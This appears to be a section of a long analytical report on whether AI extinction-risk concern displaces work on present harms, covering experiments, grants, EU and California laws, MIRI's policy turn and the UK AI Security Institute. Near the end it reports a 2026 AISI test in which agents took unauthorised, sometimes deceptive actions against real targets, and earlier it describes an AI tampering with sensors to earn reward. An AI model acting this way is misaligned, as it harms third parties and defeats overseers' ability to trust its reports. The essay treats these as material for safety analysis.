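Only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The fall of 0.42 is the only result that fits the critics' claim, but its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold, and the larger June study didn't reproduce it. However, the June result for impact is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so it doesn't rule out a small loss of concern. Participants in that study also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that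 present harms were more likely.

Participants didn't have to choose between the two dangers and could rate both a nine, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose what goes on the front page. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the extinction group doesn't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about biased software. That would require comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms. The participants answered soon after reading five headlines, so the experiments can't show the effect of several years of news coverage.

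We can infer even less from the results about policymakers. A senator hears from lobbyists, donors and constituents, and has to decide which bills get a hearing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

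Voters haven't lost interest in AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll from that month's US midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. This gives politicians a reason to act, but it doesn't show them which problem to act on, since voters may have been thinking about anything from electricity bills to human extinction.

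### Attention in 2023

Grunewald looked at five kinds of evidence from outside the laboratory: policy, internet searches, Twitter followers, funding, and a comparison with environmentalism. He works in AI governance and says he is closer to people who worry about extinction than to those who work on present harms. He published the review in December 2023, nine months after the Future of Life Institute's letter, so it covers only the first wave of publicity.

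Grunewald found that searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were more common after spring 2023 than before. He used a statistical model to estimate how interest in extinction risk affected other searches. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. He assumed that nothing except general interest in AI affects both kinds of search, which he admits is false.

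Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily Bender, who all criticise the focus on extinction, gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time the subject was in the news. Perhaps journalists who wrote about extinction also wanted to quote someone who disagreed. If so, the publicity helped the critics become better known, though it might have pushed them into talking about extinction instead of their own work.

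The policy evidence is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". But at Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction. Grunewald counts this as some evidence for displacement. The organisers said national governments and existing international processes were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation, which is reasonable if those processes have enough time and staff.

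People sometimes reply to the critics that fear of climate catastrophe hasn't distracted environmentalists from present problems such as overfishing. Grunewald isn't sure. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, so it arguably deserves more of the attention climate change gets. But an expert he cites says that rich countries turned to climate change after bringing air pollution under control, and that poor countries never forgot about air pollution. The comparison shows that displacement is possible, but not whether it has happened with AI.

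### Money

Grunewald also compared grants from two foundations that support AI ethics. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the surge of publicity about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. The MacArthur Foundation gave AI for the People $200,000 in 2021 and $350,000 in 2023, each over two years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but gave no timetable.

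These grants make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely. They are weaker evidence about slower effects, because a foundation can take months to approve a grant and years to change its priorities.

We can't compare these grants directly with spending on extinction risk. The $336 million that Loi and colleagues report for Open Philanthropy's AI safety research is one foundation's running total, while the $200 million is a pledge by ten foundations. Ord's 2020 estimate of under 0.001% of world output, or less than about $1 billion a year, includes work on pandemics and nuclear war.

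Government budgets are even harder to divide, because one office may do both kinds of work. The figures do show that some groups working on present harms received more money as concern about extinction grew.

Funding for work on present harms has been much smaller than funding for AI safety. Ford's two grants of August 2023 come to about $1 million a year, a small fraction of what Open Philanthropy could spend on AI risk. But unequal funding doesn't mean that one cause has taken money from the other. If a foundation gives $10 million a year to each and then raises its spending on AI safety to $30 million, the share for present harms falls from a half to a quarter. People working on those harms lose money only if they would otherwise have received some of the extra $20 million.

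Whether money spent on extinction risk would otherwise have gone to work on AI's present harms depends on the donor. A donor who reasons as Greaves and MacAskill do and then loses confidence in AI safety will probably give more to malaria prevention, not to audits of hiring software. If her AI safety donations have displaced anything, it is probably bednets for children. Displacement of work on present harms is more plausible at a foundation with a fixed budget for technology policy, where each program officer has to choose between that work and extinction risk.

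### Laws passed in 2025 and 2026

Laws are better evidence of what governments are willing to do than promises are. The table compares measures in the European Union and California. "High-risk" is the EU's term for uses of AI that can seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as choosing whom to hire.

| Measure | Harm addressed | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophes involving frontier models | Already in force |
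| EU duties for general-purpose models | Large-scale risks from the most capable models, secrecy about training data | Enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU ban on certain AI-made sexual images | Intimate images made without consent, child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| California AB 1883 | Employers' use of AI to read workers' emotions or neural data | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 951 | Job losses from automation (more detailed layoff notices) | 1 January 2027 |
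| California SB 813 | Breaches of state AI law (voluntary audits by accredited bodies) | Criteria for auditors due by 1 May 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Dismissal or discipline decided by AI alone | 1 July 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Discrimination and other harm in fields such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Injury from products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
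| California AB 1405 | Unreliable or biased auditors | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |

At the start of December 2026, the EU's rules on general-purpose models were in force and its ban on sexual images was just taking effect. Its duties for high-risk systems were at least a year away. The California laws signed in 2026 did not yet place any duties on employers or auditors.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

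The European timetable looks like what critics would predict. The EU began enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on schedule, just after postponing the rules on hiring software by sixteen months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, entered into force on 27 July. According to Steptoe's *eu ai act amendments enter into force*, it didn't suspend the duties on general-purpose models.

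The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to member states being slow to set up national authorities. It says that keeping the old date would have greatly increased costs. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that consultations found the same problems, including delays in appointing the bodies that check whether products comply. Without a standard, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants doesn't know which tests would satisfy the law, and in some countries it may not have had an authority to ask.

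None of these reasons concerns extinction. They also help explain why the other duties kept to their timetable, since the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models and doesn't have to wait for national authorities. Governments don't always state their real reasons, but the rest of the regulation suggests that its drafters were worried about costs to business. It simplifies paperwork for small and medium-sized firms, makes registration easier, and softens the duty to train staff in the use of AI. Someone who thinks concern about extinction caused the delay would need further evidence, for example that officials had moved people from writing standards for hiring software to writing rules for frontier models.

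The EU was also able to act quickly on a present harm. According to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026. That is little more than four months after the regulation entered into force. The ban covers systems designed for the purpose, as well as any other system that can predictably be made to produce such material and whose provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The same regulation lets more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect bias.

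### California and Colorado

California's 2025 decisions on AI also resembled displacement, though Governor Gavin Newsom gave other reasons for rejecting a bill on present harms. He signed SB 53, which requires certain developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. In October he vetoed a bill that would have required human review of AI decisions to dismiss or discipline workers. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that he considered the bill too broad because it would have required businesses to give notice even when they used harmless tools. He also wanted to see how well the state's forthcoming privacy rules worked. On the day of the veto he signed a law to protect children from unhealthy attachments to chatbots, so he was still willing to act on some present harms.

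A year later he signed a narrower version. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that he signed the two auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. He signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, the act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline someone. An employer that relies mainly on one must have a person check the result against other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews.

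National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and would usually have required employers to give notice before using the software. Workers got less protection than the bill's supporters had first wanted, and got it later, because businesses objected to the cost and paperwork. Newsom signed SB 947 and 12 other bills that day, some of which protect patients and students, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. A legislature that can pass this many bills at once doesn't have to choose between auditing frontier companies and protecting employees.

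Colorado is a clearer case of a state weakening its protections. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the original law, and that the state rewrote it before any court ruled. Musk has also backed campaigning about extinction, so the two camps aren't entirely separate. Still, a lawsuit against AI rules is pressure for less regulation, not a request to regulate catastrophic risk instead.

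These cases don't prove that displacement never happens. A legislator who spends a year negotiating a bill on frontier AI may never draft one on welfare-fraud software, and that omission would leave no record. But where governments did delay or weaken protections, the visible reasons were cost, slow administration and opposition to regulation.

### A bargain in Congress

Displacement could also happen through a bargain in which Congress regulates frontier companies and in exchange stops the states from passing their own laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that came close to this. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, while freezing state laws on AI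 development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also criticized the draft, saying it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. States could still protect children and regulate people and businesses that use AI. California's law on dismissals applies to employers, so it would probably survive.

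The bill would put state rules on frontier AI at greater risk than state rules on present harms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants to make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, and the bill would block new state requirements of both kinds. The bargain could therefore weaken protection against catastrophe if the federal rules turned out to be poor, even though it sounds like a sacrifice of present interests for future ones. Present-harm rules would also be in some danger if courts interpreted "developer" broadly enough to include firms that make hiring software.

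On 19 November Trahan proposed letting state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal law does, which would remove most of the conflict. By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. The question will go to a new House with a Democratic majority in January.

Many state politicians would rather divide AI regulation between the states and the federal government. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia would leave deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states and catastrophic risks to Washington. The National Governors Association made a similar proposal on 22 November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. This would reduce competition for legislators' time, since the two kinds of law would usually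 go through different legislatures. But some systems wouldn't fit the division, because a single general-purpose model might help one person write a fraudulent email and another attack a power grid.

### Where the two agendas conflict

The most direct conflict is over open model weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model. People who fear monopoly have a reason to support releasing them, and people who fear catastrophe have a reason to oppose it. But the EU's ban on sexual images shows that some people concerned with present harms also have reasons to want control. A company that runs an image generator on its own website can block users who try to undress a classmate in a photograph. Once people have downloaded the model, the company can't see what they do with it, and they may be able to remove its safeguards.

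The European Union partly allows for this difference. If users find a way around a system's safeguards, its provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how the system was released, and the regulation mentions open-source releases as an example. A provider can therefore release an open image model, but it must take reasonable precautions against abuse. A rule aimed at extinction would probably have to be stricter, because correcting a model after its release doesn't help if someone has already made a pathogen with it.

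Regulators' time is another source of conflict. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces its AI law, supervises general-purpose models. The new regulation also puts it in charge of many systems that companies build on their own models, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The office may now have to decide whether its engineers should first examine a new model's ability to help with cyberattacks or a complaint that a chatbot discriminates against some users. Under the regulation, the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the number depends on the budget. If the budget is too small, the two kinds of work will compete for staff even if nobody wants them to.

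More money would ease this conflict but not always remove it. Specialists in biological weapons can't simply take over an investigation into hiring software, and training people to do either job takes time. A regulator could publish how many staff hours it spends on each kind of harm, which would be much better evidence about displacement than a count of laws.

### Rules that serve both

Incident reports are useful to both sides because people can learn from a failure without agreeing on which future failure would be worst. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, a report may help other hospitals protect their patients and help alignment researchers understand why the agent did it. Whistleblower protections are also useful to both sides, since an employee may know about a concealed security failure or a product that discriminates.

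But the benefit depends on what companies have to report. SB 53 requires them to report only specified critical safety incidents, which wouldn't include software wrongly recommending that a warehouse worker be fired. In September, Newsom ordered officials to recommend whether to extend the requirement to cases in which developers lose control of AI. That would make the reports more useful for preventing catastrophes, but not for protecting the warehouse worker. A database for both purposes would need a category for harm to individuals, and probably a simple way for the people harmed to report it themselves.

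Audits have the same advantage and a similar limit. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the new laws cover audits of whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state AI law. An auditor might therefore check a frontier developer's safety framework one month and an employer's dismissal procedures the next. In both cases, the auditor would have to be independent of the company, keep its records for at least ten years, and report any failings along with measures to correct them.

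Companies don't have to commission these audits, though SB 813 gives them some incentive. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, a court can treat the fact that the company had an audit as relevant but not conclusive. This might encourage careful companies to find problems early, but it might also encourage others to look for the least demanding auditor, so the registration rules matter to both sides. In his order, Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and asked whether accredited auditors should work inside frontier companies.

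Even a good audit covers only what the auditor tests for. Finding that a hiring system treats men and women equally doesn't show whether a frontier model would deceive its developers. The FRONTIER Act's threshold creates a similar gap, because an employer's scoring software may use far fewer than 10²⁶ operations and still cause someone to lose her job. California's broader approach avoids this if the state accredits auditors with both kinds of expertise and companies hire them.

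## Why do some existential-risk groups work on governance and security rather than alignment?

People whose main worry is an AI catastrophe also disagree about how to prevent one. A common complaint among them is that donors set up groups to stop advanced AI from escaping human control, but many of these groups now lobby governments or test current models for misuse. These critics think too few people work on the central technical problem of aligning systems whose work is too advanced for their developers to check.

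This complaint may be that governance and security take people away from alignment, or that alignment researchers avoid the hardest problems. The best-known version is mostly about alignment researchers.

### Wentworth's postmortem

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), a "postmortem" posted on the online forum LessWrong, the researcher John Wentworth compares his colleagues to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth thinks most of them choose problems they can make progress on rather than the ones humanity must solve to survive.

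One of the hard problems is eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI system to report what it knows even when nobody can check. Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant, and its developers reward it whenever the sensors show a safe pressure. If it learns to tamper with the sensors, the operators will see safe readings even when the pressure is dangerous. Engineers normally improve a machine by finding and correcting its faults, but here they would notice nothing, and further training on the sensor readings would reward the tampering.

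Wentworth imagines two newcomers to the field. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, realises she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which one AI system challenges another's answers. He produces some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. After many people have gone through this, most of those still doing alignment research are working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

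He thinks something similar happens inside companies. An executive who wants to be first to build human-level AI but also needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt whichever theory of safety is most compatible with moving fast. Individual researchers also turn away from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, sees that a real solution can't rely on the sensors, has no idea where to start, and goes back to something easier. She may tell herself that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems.

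Wentworth mainly blames recruitment through effective altruism student clubs. He estimates that progress on the hard problems takes roughly the technical skill of someone with a physics PhD, and he would like such people to form a community mostly separate from the current field.

The story of Alice and Bob could explain how a field fills with irrelevant work, but it doesn't show that the work is irrelevant. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. He assumes that they mostly aren't, and refers readers who disagree to other posts. In one of them, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reviews research proposals. Soares expects AI systems to make a sudden leap in ability that breaks many of the properties that had kept them aligned. If he is right, a method that works on today's chatbots may fail after the leap, when alignment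 matters most. If abilities improve gradually instead, researchers can learn from each system how to align the next one, and Bob's small results may be useful.

One reviewer on LessWrong replied that much of what Wentworth attacks is a sensible preference for problems people can solve. This is fair, because a problem that matters ten times as much as another is still a worse use of a researcher's time if she is a hundred times less likely to make progress on it. The reviewer also cited Leo Gao's comment that most work in many fields is poor and that a few people do good work anyway. Another reviewer found Wentworth's account of flinching insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without attacking the central problem directly.

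In Wentworth's story, Alice is right that she was making no progress on alignment, and he doesn't criticise her for going into governance. So governance may attract capable people partly because alignment is so hard. MIRI also moved towards governance, for much the same reason.

### MIRI turns to policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to develop smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. In 2017 it began a research programme that involved more engineering, but Soares wrote at the end of 2020 that the programme had "largely failed".

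At the start of 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make enough progress in time to prevent human extinction. A poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023 gave a median forecast of nine years until human-level AI.

Meanwhile, the public had been more receptive than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-read web page for a week. Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking participants how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. MIRI decided to work towards an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. It thought this was very unlikely to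 succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of.

Soares and Yudkowsky went further. They thought people weren't yet intelligent enough to attempt alignment, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and then leave the problem to the enhanced people. Anyone who agrees with them would expect to lose very little by moving researchers from alignment to policy.

Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the longer run, and that regulators and company decision-makers lacked good technical arguments more than they lacked public pressure. She wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and work on safety standards, because she didn't expect much regulation within one to three years.

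A commenter on the MIRI announcement argued that the institute was giving up on alignment too early. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists also shared an assumption, and spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, before Einstein showed that they could do without it. The commenter was worried about an "increasing push towards policy work" and wanted more support for people with ideas of their own. This is a mild form of the complaint about governance, since the commenter also considered much policy work an important bet.

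MIRI's decision may also have discouraged other researchers, so that the field lost more than the work of MIRI's own staff. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggests that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any approach resembling agent foundations was doomed.

Much of MIRI's work since then has been the kind Alice went into. Its Technical Governance Team lists comments to US agencies on a proposed rule about reporting advanced AI development, guidance about misuse, and a framework for managing the risks of generative AI. The team asked one agency to put more emphasis on how uncertain AI capability tests are. It also studies how governments could shut down dangerous AI development if they agreed to. Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument to a wider audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

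Governments have not agreed to a halt. MIRI's leaders wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for something similar. Nobody can say how much MIRI's campaigning influenced that request, especially after a summer in which AI agents attacked real targets.

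### Britain's institute drops "safety" from its name

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that Britain's new AI Safety Institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI).

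In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was addressing through other programmes.

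Advocates of near-term governance criticised the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told The Independent that the change could leave a range of harms unaddressed, and that he didn't know whether the government still had a plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the decision "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

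AISI works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to AI being approved for military use before it was ready (Khlaaf, 2025). She wanted independent evaluators with no industry partnerships.

In this case, a public body dropped one present harm from its work and kept extreme risks, but it also kept fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms too. Kyle justified the change by citing national security and public expectations, not the importance of preventing extinction.

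Someone worried about extinction might have expected alignment to suffer as well, because a security agency usually looks for human attackers. Kyle did allow for alignment in his letter, noting that some risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country couldn't safely ignore them.

The institute has since paid for a good deal of alignment research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for researchers around the world, with over £15 million. AISI later announced the first 60 grants and another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI promised the fund $7.5 million to support ideas that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a charity that runs a funding platform, also lists Anthropic and Microsoft among the backers.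 Khlaaf's concern about industry partnerships applies here too, since AISI tests models from some of the companies that contribute to its fund.

In 2026 researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that studies the inner workings of AI models, founded a non-profit called Resolution, according to *Resolution*, a profile on the jobs website Built In Charlotte. Resolution aims to align superintelligence, and its first grant is $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that the foundation's chief executive described the grant as "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". So people from an institute with "security" in its name have started one of the best-funded alignment groups in the world, although AISI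 may now have fewer alignment researchers of its own.

### How many people do each kind of work?

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety doubled from about 300 to about 600, while the number working full-time in governance, advocacy and other non-technical roles grew from about 100 to about 500. The non-technical share therefore rose from a quarter to about 45%.

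These are rough estimates of staff at organisations that work on AI safety, and they exclude many people at universities. The non-technical figure includes about 30 people at the AI Now and Ada Lovelace institutes, which work mainly on present harms, so it overstates how many people work on preventing a catastrophe through governance.

Technical safety is also broader than alignment. If we count each group under its main subject, about 120 of the 600 people test models or work on AI security. Another 120 or so work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only about eight are at groups devoted to agent foundations, MIRI's old subject.

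These numbers fit Wentworth's complaint about hard problems better than they fit the complaint about governance. But people can work on the central problem without doing agent foundations research. Studying debate could count as work on that problem, for example, though Wentworth thinks Bob's debate research won't lead to progress.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field since 2005, shows a similar change. Foundational and strategic work accounts for 67% of the events up to 2013 but only 6% of those from 2024 to mid-2026, while technical safety rises to about 60%. The early figure means little because it is based on only nine events, but the recent ones are more informative. Of the 82 non-grant events since 2024, 26 concern governance, 12 interpretability and 12 model evaluation. The dataset's creator warns that the counts depend on how thoroughly each period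 was covered.

### Where does the money go?

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The foundation was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, more than the sum in Greaves and MacAskill's AI example.

Coefficient Giving's totals don't show how much goes to alignment, because fieldbuilding (recruiting and supporting people who may work on AI safety) can take a large share. The foundation gave Kairos, which supports university groups and new organisations, $50 million for two years. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records roughly $764 million in individual grants, of which about $326 million went to fieldbuilding, more than to any other kind of work. For 2023, it records $18.4 million for governance and $24.6 million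 for technical safety.

Some evidence suggests that testing crowded out other technical work for a time. Longterm Wiki (2026) cites an analysis of $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2024, which found that 68% went to evaluating models and building benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare them. This left about $9 million for everything else, including alignment. The 2026 grant to Resolution is almost eighteen times that amount, though Resolution will probably spend it over several years. If donors neglected alignment in 2024, the biggest of them has since done a lot to correct that.

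Other funders have different preferences. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million in 2026 to work that includes AI model safety and protection against biological and cyber attacks. It expects $100 million from the Astralis Foundation, which funds AI governance in Europe and international cooperation with Asia, among other things. Jaan Tallinn, who has long funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, wants restrictions such as off-switches and speed limits on AI development. Manifund's figures are often best guesses, and they include some money more than once because funders give to each other.

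Many groups also combine several kinds of work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a research organisation that planned to spend its new funding on research and fieldbuilding.

| Group | Stated aim | Outputs and activities |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Help humanity get through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI safely | Comments on US rules, campaigning for a halt, some research |
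| AISI | Build up evidence on the most serious AI risks for policymakers | Tests of advanced models, grants for alignment research |
| Resolution | Align superintelligence | New in 2026 and hiring theorists, experimenters and engineers |
| FAR.AI | Expand research on the safety of advanced AI | Research and fieldbuilding |
| Kairos | Bring more talented people into AI safety | University groups, events, help for new organisations |

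A critic who counted only groups with "alignment" in their stated aim would leave out most of AISI's grants, but counting everyone in "AI safety" would include people who organise student events.

### When does buying time help?

MIRI puts governance first mainly because alignment researchers need more time. A simple model shows when this makes sense. Suppose 600 people work on alignment and dangerous AI is five years away, so they can do 3,000 researcher-years of work before it arrives. Half of them could instead move to governance and try to delay dangerous AI by ten years.

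| Work needed to solve alignment | Nobody moves | Half move and win no delay | Half move and win ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 researcher-years | Solved | Not solved | Solved |
| 4,000 researcher-years | Not solved | Not solved | Solved |
| 6,000 researcher-years | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |

If solving alignment takes 2,500 researcher-years, moving any of the 600 researchers to governance is a bad gamble, because they would have solved it by staying in research. If it takes 4,000, governance is the only hope, and even a small chance of a delay is better than none. If it takes 6,000, even a ten-year delay is enough only if at least 400 of them stay in research, and no delay is long enough if all 600 leave.

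MIRI and its critics disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. In the discussion of the MIRI announcement, someone answering for the institute accepted that their eagerness for governments to intervene depended largely on the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. Another participant worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment research then appeared to make progress, even if the progress wasn't real.

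In the model, researchers are interchangeable and each year of work brings the solution closer by the same amount. If solving alignment depends on an idea like Einstein's, a few unusual people may matter more than hundreds of ordinary researcher-years. The model also exaggerates the competition for staff. A lawyer who drafts a treaty on AI wouldn't otherwise have worked on eliciting latent knowledge, so hiring her costs alignment research only her salary. The loss is greater when someone like Alice leaves, or when a research institute changes its mission. When MIRI announced such a change, a supporter commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the announcement wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge would be good at policy and public outreach.

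If a delay does come, people also have to be ready to use it. Another commenter there made this point about research on mind uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer, which some people hope would give us smarter researchers. If that work starts only after governments agree to a pause, and the pause is short, much of it will be spent training people. The same is true of alignment, so a campaign for a three-year pause would be worth much more if several hundred researchers already had good ideas to test when the pause began.

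### Other reasons for governance and security work

Even if researchers solved alignment, governments would still have work to do, because a terrorist or dictator could misuse a system that obeyed its user perfectly. Greaves and MacAskill count both policy work and technical research among the ways to reduce AI risk, so working on governance is consistent with longtermism, though a longtermist who chooses it may be more useful elsewhere.

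Another good reason to work on security is that it gives quick feedback, which makes mistakes easier to find. If a tester finds that a new model would help someone attack a hospital, the company can fix the model before release and the tester can check the fix. In alignment, nobody can yet test whether a method will work on a system more intelligent than any human.

But quick feedback also helps Bob keep his funding. Donors can count the flaws that a testing team found last year, whereas a theorist may have nothing to show after three years even if she is on the right track. A funder can partly avoid favoring quick results by deciding in advance how much to spend on research that may produce nothing for years. The grant to Resolution will test whether money on this scale can attract enough capable people. If Wentworth is right about how much skill the hard problems require, the shortage of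 people could outlast the shortage of money.

Governments are also more willing to pay for protection against attacks than for research on hypothetical superintelligence. The week Kyle renamed the institute, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI at a summit in Paris, partly because, it said, the agreement lacked practical clarity about global governance. Given that position, the government might have closed an institute that presented its work only as "safety". Instead, AISI gained a new team and, within six months, a fund for alignment research.

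However, an institute that depends on a government's security priorities can lose part of its work when those priorities change. The institute's remit included bias in 2023 but no longer did in 2025, and a future minister could drop misaligned AI in the same way. Officials who think mainly about human attackers may also overlook misaligned AI. One comment listed by MIRI suggested that a US framework for managing generative AI risks should include risks from misaligned systems. Alignment researchers therefore have reason to take the security agencies' money, but also to keep funders who don't depend on those agencies.

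### Are security testing and alignment still separate?

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test of how well several advanced models could carry out a cybersecurity task. In 10 of the 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Some of these actions involved deception, which nobody had told the agents to use. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

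The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the safeguards that public versions have. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude it couldn't complete the task without exceeding its limits. But the faulty instructions don't fully explain what happened, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed to complete the task as intended and exceeded its limits anyway.

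Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents shortly before. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether those were publicity stunts for powerful new products. This is less plausible for AISI, which has no AI model to sell. The report was embarrassing for the institute because the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports.

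AISI ran the test as a security exercise, to find out how much these models could do in a cyberattack. It also learned about alignment, because the agents pursued their goal by means that nobody had authorised. The testers hadn't told the agents to avoid such behaviour, partly because they weren't sure that models with alignment training needed to be told. AISI is now analysing the incident from both a cybersecurity and an alignment perspective. Testers who study only how humans might misuse agents that can act on the internet will miss part of the danger.

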